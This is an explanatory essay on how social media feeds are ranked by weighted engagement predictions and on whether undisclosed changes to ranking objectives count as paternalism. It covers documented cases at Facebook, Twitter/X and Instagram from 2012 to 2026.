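# Who sets the goal of a feed: undisclosed changes to ranking objectives, paternalism, and user control

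## How a feed is ranked, and what paternalism means

A social media feed is the list of posts that a person sees on opening Facebook, X, YouTube or TikTok. Older feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Now software chooses and orders the posts, and the company that runs the service decides what the ordering should achieve, such as more comments, more viewing time or better answers in user surveys. The feed's ranking objective is the quantity that the company sets its software to maximise. The company can change this objective overnight without telling users.

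People disagree about whether, and when, it is wrong for a company to change how it ranks a feed without telling users. Some philosophers call it paternalism when a company adjusts a feed for its users' own good. Others think the wrong is in not telling users, or that users should have set the goal themselves. Which objection applies depends partly on how the company reorders the feed.

### How the software orders a feed

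In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the design that the big platforms share. A platform holds too many posts to score every one for every visitor without slowing down the app, so its software first makes a rough selection of a few hundred, a step engineers call candidate generation. X draws its candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool of other posts, according to its 2026 documentation.

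Next, a machine-learning model estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. It relies above all on records of how people with similar histories responded to similar posts, and it estimates the probability of each kind of response separately. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's January 2026 code release covers fifteen kinds, including likes, replies, reposts, blocks and reports. Most of these probabilities are small. Narayanan notes that on most platforms people engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%.

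The company also gives each kind of response a number, its weight. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum has one term for each kind of response, and the post with the highest total goes to the top. A weight can be negative, which lowers the total of a post the user would probably report. The system then makes a few adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen.

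People choose the weights. In 2010 Facebook's engineers set nearly everything by hand, in a formula called EdgeRank that combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item (photos counted for more than text) and the item's age. Machine learning has since replaced the manual estimates, but people still set the weights by hand, at least in the later Facebook formula that Narayanan pieced together from company statements and leaked documents.

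Ranking weights can be very lopsided. Twitter, now X, published its weights in March 2023. The former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen read them as making a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets, which would make one reply worth 54 likes. His post appears in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X published its ranking parameters again in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In the new parameters, copying a post's link was worth 40 likes, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

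In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan pointed out that the code Twitter released in 2023 did not contain the weights. Twitter kept them in a separate file because it needed to adjust them frequently, and the published copy had already changed once before the commentary came out. So the numbers that determine what a feed rewards can sit in a short settings file, which an employee can edit without changing the rest of the system.

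### Two posts and one changed number

Take a user with two candidate posts and a feed that counts only likes and comments. The model gives post A a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. It gives post B 0.08 and 0.04. (These chances are high by real standards, which makes the sums easier to read.)

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
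|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

With both weights at 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.12, so A ranks first. If the company raises the weight on comments to 15, A scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and B scores 0.08 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.68, so B ranks first. The posts, the user and the model's predictions of what she will do have not changed.

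If w is the weight on comments, A scores 0.20 + 0.01w and B scores 0.08 + 0.04w, so B overtakes A when w passes 4. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 would have swapped the two posts, but raising it from 1 to 3 would not have. Only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling both would double every score and leave the order unchanged. Allen's ratio, in which a reply counts as much as 54 likes, is far above 4.

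The score also doesn't reflect why people comment. B may be a cousin's engagement announcement or a stranger's insult to the user's home town. If both have a 0.04 chance of drawing a comment, the formula gives them the same credit for comments.

### Four ways to change the order

The company could also get B above A by changing the objective outright. For example, it could replace likes and comments in the sum with the predicted chance that the user will later tell a survey the post was worth her time. There is no sharp line between a new objective and a new weight. Before the edit, comments supplied about 5 per cent of A's score and a third of B's; afterwards they supply 43 per cent and 88 per cent. The edit changes only one parameter, but a feed that ranked mostly by likes now ranks largely by comments. A large enough change of weight therefore counts as a change of goal when deciding what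 users should know.

Platforms also retrain their models on new user behaviour, which changes the probabilities but not the weights. Suppose that, with weights of 1 and 15, a retrained model raises A's chance of a comment from 0.01 to 0.04. A's score rises to 0.80, and A passes B again. Nobody at the company decided to favour A. The objective is the same, but the system's estimate of which post serves it has changed.

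Removal makes a post ineligible for the feed, however the ranking is weighted. Demotion falls between removal and ordinary ranking. The company leaves the post available but lowers its rank. A small demotion can have a disproportionately large effect. In a simulation for his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reduced the chance that users would see a post in their feeds. A 10 per cent reduction hardly affected the post's reach, but a 20 per cent reduction cut it tenfold, because people who missed the post couldn't share it.

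Removal is the easiest change for a user to notice, but only if she already knew about the post and finds it gone when she follows a link or looks at a friend's page. She might notice a new objective over some weeks as a change in the feed's character, such as longer videos or more quarrels, but she could not tell it from a new weight, a retrained model or a change in what her friends were posting. A single weight change is very hard to notice, because she never sees the order that the old weights would have produced, and the contents of the feed change from hour to hour anyway. Narayanan observes that even the person who wrote a demoted post may not find out, since followers still see it in their feeds and reach varies widely without any interference. In practice, users learn of a change to a ranking objective when the company tells them, or when someone outside measures it or leaks it.

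### Two definitions of paternalism

Suppose the company in the example raised the comment weight only because its managers believe people are happier when a feed gets them talking. The managers did not ask users what they wanted, would have made the change even if users had objected, and did not announce it. Is this paternalism?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person by doing something, or by leaving something undone, on three conditions:

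- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented to it;
- the actor does it only because he or she believes it will improve that person's welfare, or in some way promote that person's interests, values or good.

The comment weight clearly meets the condition about consent, since Dworkin's wording covers someone who has neither agreed nor refused because she does not know what is going on. It also meets the condition about motive, since the motive is part of the example. Dworkin calls the remaining condition, interference, the hardest to define. He describes a father who doubts that one child can manage money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim on the inheritance, so the father does not seem to interfere with the child's liberty. A user whose feed moves B above A may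 be in the same position, since it is far from obvious that she had a claim to any particular order.

Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020) argue in *Epistemic Paternalism Online* that a real ranking change of this sort, Facebook's 2019 Click-Gap measure, fails the interference condition. Click-Gap demoted posts from low-quality websites, but users could still post what they had posted before and follow whomever they liked, and not getting the feed one wants hardly limits what one can do. This reasoning about liberty also applies to the comment weight, but their reasoning about autonomy applies less well. They held that demoting misinformation protects autonomy because people generally want their beliefs to be accurate. A weight on comments doesn't protect anyone from misinformation, and they allow that recommendations that instill and reinforce convictions can encroach on autonomy. Still, a modest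 change in the order of posts looks like a weak case of interference.

They conclude that Dworkin's definition is at fault and borrow another from the philosopher Shane Ryan. It has two conditions, which the three philosophers' later book calls Insensitivity and Expected Improvement. The first is that someone acts regardless of what they believe the other person wants. The second is that they do so only because they judge that the act may or will advance that person's ends. Ryan does not require interference, and he explains why with the example of a mother whose son has moved into a flat with no smoke alarm. She expects him to refuse if she offers to buy one, so she buys it before she visits and brings it with her. She has not limited his freedom at all, yet her conduct seems paternalistic.

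By Ryan's definition the company in the example is a paternalist. By Dworkin's it probably is not.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Users might say in surveys that they wish they could stop scrolling at midnight, and the company might respond by shutting off the feed then, without asking anyone or offering a way round it. This would meet Dworkin's three conditions, because it interferes with users' liberty, without their consent, for their own good. But the company would be acting on what it believed its users' wishes were, so Ryan's insensitivity condition would not be met, and this much heavier intervention would not be paternalism on Ryan's definition.

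Dropping the interference condition makes the definition of paternalism too broad. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, imagines a driver who stops at a red light purely because the pedestrian crossing the road will be better off alive, without considering what the pedestrian would prefer. The driver meets Ryan's two conditions, but nobody would call the driver paternalistic. A company that filters scams out of a feed solely to protect its users, without consulting them, would also count as paternalistic under these conditions. Donohue argues that paternalism is objectionable when someone acts on a matter that is properly another person's to decide, so applying this view to a feed requires settling whose decision its ranking is.

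Paternalism here means acting for another person's good without regard to that person's wishes. This section leaves open whether it also requires interference. When the good is what a person knows or believes, philosophers call it epistemic paternalism. Ordering alone may be enough for it. In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson cites experiments in which the order of the evidence affects the conclusion people draw, and counts controlling that order as one way of interfering with someone's inquiry. Jackson adds that paternalism has to be intentional. Retraining that makes a model drift towards B as behaviour changes would therefore not count, because nobody intends the drift for anyone's good. Jackson also suggests that the interference must be significant, but doesn't settle how much is enough.

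Both definitions require the actor to have a single motive, the other person's good. Dworkin says "only because" and Ryan says "just because". For feeds, this requirement matters more than the difference between the definitions over interference, because companies seldom have one motive. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits per day among the outcomes that platforms tune their feeds to maximise, because these represent attention that the platforms can sell to advertisers. If the managers in the example also expected more comments to bring more visits, and would not have acted otherwise, neither definition strictly applies. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong. If it isn't, many real changes to ranking objectives are not paternalism, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

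### Which wishes?

Ryan's definition depends on what a person wants, which a platform can learn from her stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. A revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, and ranking by engagement relies on it almost entirely. The two often differ. For example, someone can say in a survey that she wants less political anger in her feed and then stop at every angry post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based ranking selected for them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest. In *Shape Your Feed* (2026), Meta engineers Xu, Qi and colleagues describe a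 persistent discrepancy between users' explicit interests and what behavioural ranking delivers. They rank posts by combining a score for stated interest with the probability of a click, though the two do not naturally share a scale.

The distinction between revealed and stated preferences affects whether the managers can be called insensitive to users' wishes. They might reply that they did consider those wishes, since people comment on posts like B and must therefore want them. That reply relies on revealed preference. If a company may always infer wishes from behaviour, it will almost never count as ignoring them, whereas if stated preferences are the standard, it ignores them whenever it fails to ask.

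The distinction also separates what Dworkin calls weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalism interferes only with the means people choose, when those means would defeat their own ends. Strong paternalism overrides ends that the paternalist considers mistaken. Suppose the user has said that she wants to keep up with her friends, and the company raises the comment weight because her friends' posts keep ranking too low for her to see. At most, the company has corrected the means to her end. If she has said she wants quiet reading, and the managers raise the weight because they think conversation would be better for her, they have replaced her end with theirs.

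### Paternalism with and without secrecy

The company in the example had high-minded motives and did not disclose that it had changed the ranking objective. Either can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

Click-Gap was paternalistic, at least on Ryan's definition, even though it wasn't secret. Facebook announced the measure and said that it was fighting misinformation. Castro and colleagues still class it as epistemic paternalism, because Facebook wanted its users to be better informed and, they think, would have kept the measure even after learning that users didn't want it. Announcing such a measure does not make a company any more responsive to what its users want.

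Facebook's emotional contagion experiment was secret but not paternalistic, because it was not meant to benefit the users. For a week in 2012, the company filtered positive posts from some users' feeds and negative posts from others' to see whether their moods would change accordingly. None of the 689,003 people in the experiment knew about it. Castro and colleagues, who say the company acted out of curiosity, think the experiment was wrong mainly because it used people in a way they had no chance to agree to.

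A change to the comment weight can fall anywhere on this grid. If the company silently raises the weight for users' own good, the change is both secret and, by Ryan's definition, paternalistic. If the company announces that it is raising the weight because more comments bring more visits and advertising revenue, the change is neither. Users may strongly dislike it, but the company has not deceived them or claimed to be helping them.

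Secrecy also comes in degrees. Dworkin discusses a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that more students will take it. The students can see where the food is, but they do not know that someone put it there to influence them. Someone who knows that software orders her feed, but not what the ordering is for, is in much the same position. She learns the purpose if the company states its goal. If the company only publishes the weights, she can see part of the mechanism but not what it is for. For example, knowing that copying a link counts for 40 likes does not tell her whether X thinks link-copying is good for her or good for X.

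On Dworkin's definition, however, silence can help to make an act paternalistic. He counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference, along with threats and lies. If users have a right to know what their feeds are ranked to achieve, then a company that changes the goal for their benefit without telling them has interfered with them, and the comment weight meets all three of his conditions. Otherwise, it probably does not. Dworkin accepts that the concept of paternalism is no longer purely descriptive when a case depends on whether someone has a right to some information. Calling the silent change paternalistic in his sense therefore presupposes a view about what platforms are obliged to disclose to their users.

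## Documented changes to ranking goals, and what users were told

Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) have all changed what their feeds favour, and their users have found out in different ways. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive announced a new goal on the day it began to take effect. In 2023, according to one well-sourced account, Twitter greatly boosted its owner's posts without telling anyone beforehand. Most cases fall between these two, because companies tend to announce the purpose of a change but not the numbers behind it.

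### The emotional contagion experiment, 2012

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. For one group, it hid each post containing at least one positive word with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. It did the same with negative words for another group, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. A hidden post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear the next time the feed loaded. This was closer to temporary removal than to a change in ranking weights, but for that week Facebook ran these feeds for a purpose their users did not know about.

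Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the study with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They found that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves (a drop of 0.1 percentage points) and slightly more negative ones. These people also wrote about 3 per cent fewer words in total, a decline of obvious interest to a company that depends on its users' posts.

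Users learned of the experiment in June 2014, almost two and a half years later, because the three researchers published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) reported that Facebook had relied on its terms of service instead of asking for explicit permission. But Facebook added the word "research" to its terms only in May 2012, four months after the experiment, according to *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014). Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, whether or not its policy contained the word "research".

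In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on human subjects. He was still concerned that it may not have fully respected informed consent and people's chance to opt out.

Kramer apologised and said Facebook had wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts leave people feeling left out. He said it was also concerned that friends' negativity might make people avoid visiting Facebook. The paper described the study as one of Facebook's continual ranking tests, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging. These motives are more commercial than curiosity, which Castro and colleagues give as the reason for the experiment.

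### "Meaningful social interactions", 2018

Facebook's best-known change of goal was also one of its most public. "I'm changing the goal I give our product teams," Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 11 January 2018, in a post that Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news* quotes from a Reuters report. The goal changed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. The company began changing the feed the same day, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Nieman Lab reported that Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, warned that people would see fewer videos and other posts from publishers and businesses.

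Facebook did not tell users how it would measure meaning. The method became public in 2021 through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Facebook used a points system called MSI, after the initials of the new goal. In the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. A text comment earned 15 to 30 points, depending partly on its length, but a single-character comment earned nothing, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The comment weight of 15 that moved B to the top in the example of posts A and B was therefore at the low end of Facebook's actual range.

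Facebook set these points partly by running experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments. From the results, its staff predicted how many more original posts the recipients would write. Comments therefore scored highly at least partly because they kept people posting, which isn't what most users would have understood by "meaningful".

The company also had a reason for hurrying that it left out of the announcement, which mentioned only the benefit to users. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that Facebook drew up the plan quickly in December 2017, after a run of internal charts showed declines in engagement. This doesn't prove that Zuckerberg's stated reason was false, since a feed that gets friends talking could be good for both them and Facebook.

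Some of Facebook's own data scientists wrote in a memo that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on some of the most important public posts, including political ones and news, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the memo's complaint about the new formula's effect on public content on Facebook.

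### The angry face, 2017 to 2020

One of those weights predated the 2018 announcement, and Facebook did not disclose it. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed from internal documents that, from 2017, the ranking software counted a reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Zuckerberg had encouraged users to put the angry face on posts they disliked. The software therefore treated this sign of dislike as a strong reason to show more of the same kind of content.

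In 2019, Facebook's staff proposed lowering the weight, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half times that of a like, and by that September different emojis earned between 0 and 2 points. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Post that people will find a way to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. His explanation doesn't apply to users who pressed the angry face because they were angry.

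### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook prepared 63 temporary measures that it called "break glass". On 5 November, two days after the vote, the company confirmed to reporters that it was demoting posts with election misinformation and limiting the spread of some live video, according to Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020). Anyone who followed the news could learn about these steps as they took effect.

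Facebook was much less open about another change. It gave news publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" score, which normally played a minor part in ranking. Several days after the U.S. election, Zuckerberg agreed to give the score more weight, according to a New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *After the U.S. Election, Facebook Adjusted Its News Feed to Show News*. Traffic rose for CNN, NPR and the Times itself, and fell for partisan sites such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left. Users and publishers found out because employees talked to the Times, according to Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize ‘authoritative’ news outlets*. In December Facebook confirmed that it had reversed the change, which a spokesman described as a temporary way to limit inaccurate claims about the election, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook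 reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

That same month Facebook (2020) published its own account of the election, *A Look at Facebook and US 2020 Elections*. The company described the extra demotions and the limits on live video, which applied to particular kinds of post, but didn't mention the publisher score, a weight that affected all the news in the feed.

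The description of the measures as "temporary" was also only partly accurate. Dean Jackson's *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) draws on a leaked memo he helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The memo gives start and end dates for twelve of the measures. Facebook withdrew several of them around the beginning of December 2020, brought them back after the attack and withdrew them again in the following weeks. It had not stopped demoting videos from publishers with low quality scores by the time it gave the committee its list of measures.

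Of all the cases, this one most plausibly served people other than the company and the individual user. Facebook said it was protecting an election while officials were still counting votes. The changes probably went against its commercial interest, since some employees who wanted to keep them accepted that people might spend less time on the site.

### Did the emergency measures spoil an experiment?

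During these same weeks, academics and employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, were running a large experiment on Facebook. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, they gave some users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in Science in 2023. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and concluded that algorithms might not be the root cause of trends such as growing polarisation.

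In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the emergency measures had changed the control group's ranked feed partway through the study, and that the 2023 paper had not reported them. Using a separate set of Meta data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24 per cent in a period beginning on election day. They argued that the measures might explain a considerable part of the advantage that Guess and colleagues had credited to the ranked feed.

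The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them on or after election day. If the measures cut untrustworthy content by 24 per cent on those 51 days, and people saw about the same amount each day, the ranked feed would still have had an advantage without the measures, but of roughly 32 per cent instead of 41. If the cut had applied throughout the experiment, the advantage would have been about 22 per cent.

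These figures are only a rough guide, because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports of misinformation against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual accuracy. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the 24 per cent is too low.

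Science published the criticism in September 2024, with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. They stood by their conclusions but agreed that their results applied only to the ranking in use at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had stated publicly that it was changing the algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. Ordinary users had little hope of keeping track of such changes if scientists studying the feed that month could lose sight of one that Facebook had partly announced.

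### Elon Musk's posts, 2023

On 14 February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its ranking to favour Elon Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier. During the Super bowl on Sunday 12 February, a post by President Biden had drawn about 29 million views and a similar one by Musk about 9 million. Musk's cousin James, who worked at Twitter, messaged engineers in the middle of the night about a problem with engagement, and some 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, Musk's posts were bypassing the usual filters and the software was boosting them by a factor of 1,000.

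Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 raises a score of 0.001 to 1, well above post A's original 0.21. Perhaps because the boost was so crude, this is one of the few ranking changes that users noticed themselves. Many opened the app and found it full of Musk's posts. Sources inside the company explained the cause to Platformer.

Musk denied Platformer's report a few days later. He wrote that his likes and views over six months, relative to his follower count, showed that Twitter had not boosted him above normal levels, and he blamed a bug that had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts. The report therefore depends on Platformer's sources, though their accounts were detailed and users had seen something odd. The code that Twitter released at the end of March couldn't settle the question because it didn't show what the software did in February. If the report is right, nobody claimed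 that the change was good for users.

### Instagram's limit on political posts, 2024 and 2025

Instagram announced on 9 February 2024 that it and Threads, both owned by Meta, would stop recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow. Posts from accounts they did follow would appear as before. Meta turned the limit on by default for everyone and added a setting to remove it, but many users discovered the limit only in late March, when instructions for turning it off spread across Instagram.

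The setting is a topic control, since it turns one subject up or down without changing the ranking objective. It belongs among these cases because Meta chose how much political content from strangers hundreds of millions of people would see by default, and told them in a blog post that most of them probably never read.

Meta justified reducing political content by saying that people wanted less of it. Facebook had given a similar reason in 2021, when it told reporters that it was testing reductions in response to research and feedback. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the opposite policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, saying that people had begun to ask for political content again. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that users could choose less, standard or more political content, with standard as the default. Neither announcement included figures that outsiders could check.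 The reversal came 13 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and critics suspected a political motive that Meta had not stated.

### X's Grok-based recommender, 2026

X's recent change is the hardest to classify because its owner, Musk, announced it, but in posts that users could easily miss. In the autumn of 2025 he said that Grok, the AI model made by his company xAI, would read every post on X and match people with whatever would interest them most. He also expected this to help small accounts that the old system overlooked.

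It is less clear that X changed the goal. The code it released in January 2026 still ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses. A new prediction model, like retraining the old one, can reorder every feed without changing the goal. But X didn't publish its ranking parameters again until August, so until then nobody outside the company could tell whether the weights had changed along with the model.

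On 26 January 2026 the European Commission extended an inquiry into X's recommender systems that it had opened in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommenders, including the effects of the "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" (Commission statement, quoted in CGTN, *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*, 2026). A finding on those risks would not by itself settle whether X had told its users enough.

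On the same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's features on X, such as image editing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the outcome of the Grok investigation as open on 3 December 2026. The Commission has not announced a decision on the recommender either. In July it approved X's plan to reverse violations of the Act, but nothing indicates that this closed the recommender inquiry.

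### The cases side by side

In the table, "told" means the company made the change public by the time it took effect, even if many users missed the news. If more than one of the last three columns has an entry, the motives were mixed.

| Change | Were users told? | Benefit to users | Benefit to the company | Benefit to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, emotional contagion experiment, 2012 | Not told | Claimed: finding out whether friends' posts make people unhappy | Admitted later: worry that negative posts drive people away | None claimed |
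| Facebook, reaction emoji worth five likes, 2017 | Not told | None claimed publicly | Reported: more engagement | None claimed |
| Facebook, "meaningful social interactions", 2018 | Partly: the goal, but not the points | Claimed: more contact with friends and family | Reported from leaked documents: reversing a fall in engagement | None claimed |
| Facebook, election measures, 2020 | Partly: some demotions, but not the publisher score | Claimed: more reliable news | None claimed; possible loss of time on the site | Claimed: protecting the election |
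| Twitter, boost to Musk's posts, 2023 | Not told; Musk denies the boost | None claimed | Reported: more reach for the owner | None claimed |
| Instagram, limit on political posts, 2024 | Told in a blog post; on by default | Claimed: people wanted less politics | None claimed | None claimed |
| Instagram, limit reversed, 2025 | Told | Claimed: people wanted politics again | None claimed; critics suspected a political motive | None claimed |
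| X, Grok-based recommender, 2026 | Partly: the new model, but not whether the weights changed | Claimed: more interesting posts | None claimed | Claimed: more reach for small accounts |

Whenever a company announced a change, even in part, it claimed that the change would benefit users. The evidence of benefits to companies comes mostly from leaks and from Kramer's apology. One would expect any business to present its changes this way, and doing so doesn't show that the public reasons were insincere. But an announcement is poor evidence of a company's whole motive, since the 2018 announcement, read alone, makes the company seem to have acted purely for its users' good.

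### How much the known cases leave out

Each case in the table came to light because a company announced the change, an employee leaked it or users spotted it. The table therefore omits changes that stayed hidden, and can't be used to estimate how common undisclosed changes are. Three of its eight rows are marked "not told", but the true share could be far higher, because large platforms adjust their ranking all the time and most adjustments are too small to attract a reporter. Many of those would also be too small to count as a change of goal.

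The election measures give a rare indication of what share of changes becomes public. Jackson could find public descriptions of only twelve of the 63, and those came from a leak, even though the measures concerned one of the most closely watched events in the world and a congressional committee obtained the full list. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms even afterwards, whereas scientists register their experiments in advance. They add that a company that knew researchers were studying it could adjust its ranking to look better, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so.

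Four of the table's eight rows concern Facebook, largely because Haugen copied its documents and Congress investigated it. TikTok and YouTube do not appear, but their absence is little evidence of how often they change their goals or what they say when they do.

In some respects, it has become harder for outsiders to check how platforms change their rankings. Bagchi and colleagues could measure the 24 per cent drop only because Meta had shared data on the links people viewed, and by 2024 Meta had not updated that data for two years. NYU CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* describes a way for researchers to reorder people's feeds without a platform's help. Researchers can use it to test a ranking of their own, but they still can't use it to find out when or why a company has changed its ranking. When the contagion study came out, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told MIT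 Technology Review (2014) that it worried her less than everything Facebook had not published, and that "we have no idea" what else the company does every day.

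## The view that platforms may change the goal for users' own good

Software companies constantly change their products without asking anyone, and few people think every such change is wrong. Castro and colleagues start from this fact and look for a rule to determine which changes a developer may make alone. Their rule, adapted from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that a change is permissible if it exposes nobody to treatment they could reasonably reject.

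Disliking a change is not enough to reject it reasonably. To apply the rule, they go through the groups a change affects and ask what complaint each could make. A change might, for instance, harm people, limit their freedom, or use them without their agreement. They then weigh these complaints against the reasons for the change, so a serious reason outweighs a minor complaint. They admit that their list of considerations is incomplete and leaves out justice and special relationships.

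### A calendar tool and an experiment

In April 2018 Facebook shut off a tool that let other apps read the events a user was hosting or attending. The apps could copy those events into the user's calendar, but they could also get private information about people who had never agreed to share it. After the change, users of the apps had to enter events by hand, and developers had to meet stricter requirements or do without the tool. Castro and colleagues consider both burdens minor, since everyone could still put events in a calendar. They argue that protecting other people's privacy mattered much more, so nobody could reasonably reject the change.

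The emotional contagion experiment fails the same test. The three philosophers grant that Facebook may have put some people at risk of harm, but they rely mainly on a principle they call Consent, which says that there is a strong but not absolute reason to avoid using people in ways they cannot consent to. Facebook let people think they were on the normal site while it used them as experimental subjects. The only opposing reason the philosophers find is the company's curiosity. Facebook would also have done better to ask for 689,003 volunteers from its user base of about a billion.

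A defender of Facebook might answer that web companies constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a site to different people, and that anyone who uses a site accepts this. Castro and colleagues reply that in ordinary A/B testing the company might adopt any of the versions, whereas Facebook gave these people a defective one. This reply is weaker than the rest of their case. Kramer later admitted a worry that negative posts drive people away. If that worry led Facebook to consider filtering out such posts permanently, then the altered feeds were versions it might have adopted. Even so, Facebook could have asked for volunteers.

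### Click-Gap

Facebook announced Click-Gap and applied it worldwide on 10 April 2019. Rosen and Lyons (2019), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, explained that it uses a map of the web that places sites with many links to and from other sites near the centre and sites with few links at the edge. Click-Gap identifies sites that get far more clicks from Facebook than their place on the map would suggest, and ranks posts that link to them lower. Meta's *Links to Domains and Pages with High "Click-Gap"* later described the method more simply, as comparing a site's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet.

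Neither version checks whether an article is true. In Donohue's examples, the gap is small for the New York Times, whose readers arrive by many routes, and large for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that runs online influence operations and writes articles to attract clicks inside Facebook. She points out that the measure will also demote some good articles, and may favour the mainstream press over small publications.

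Castro and colleagues argue that Click-Gap meets both of Ryan's conditions, that Facebook acted regardless of people's wishes and only for their good. They cite Mosseri, who compared Facebook's responsibility to that of teachers, among others. A teacher doesn't drop a lesson because the class objects, and Castro and colleagues believe Facebook likewise wouldn't have dropped Click-Gap if users had objected, since the public and governments were pressing it to fight fake news.

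The evidence for both conditions is mixed. Rosen and Lyons wrote that people often tell Facebook they dislike misinformation and clickbait, and Donohue sees the company's research into what users want as a reason to doubt that it acted regardless of their wishes. But a company can do what its users want and still be ready to do it if they didn't want it. In *Types of Content We Demote*, Meta presents its demotions as a response to people's feedback, but also says that they apply "for everyone". Determining whether Facebook was insensitive to users' wishes would require knowing what it would have done if their feedback had been the opposite.

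The pressure from governments is a bigger problem for the philosophers' argument. They cite it to show that Facebook would have ignored its users' objections, but if Facebook was giving in to pressure, it was not acting only because it wanted users to know more, so the second condition is not met.

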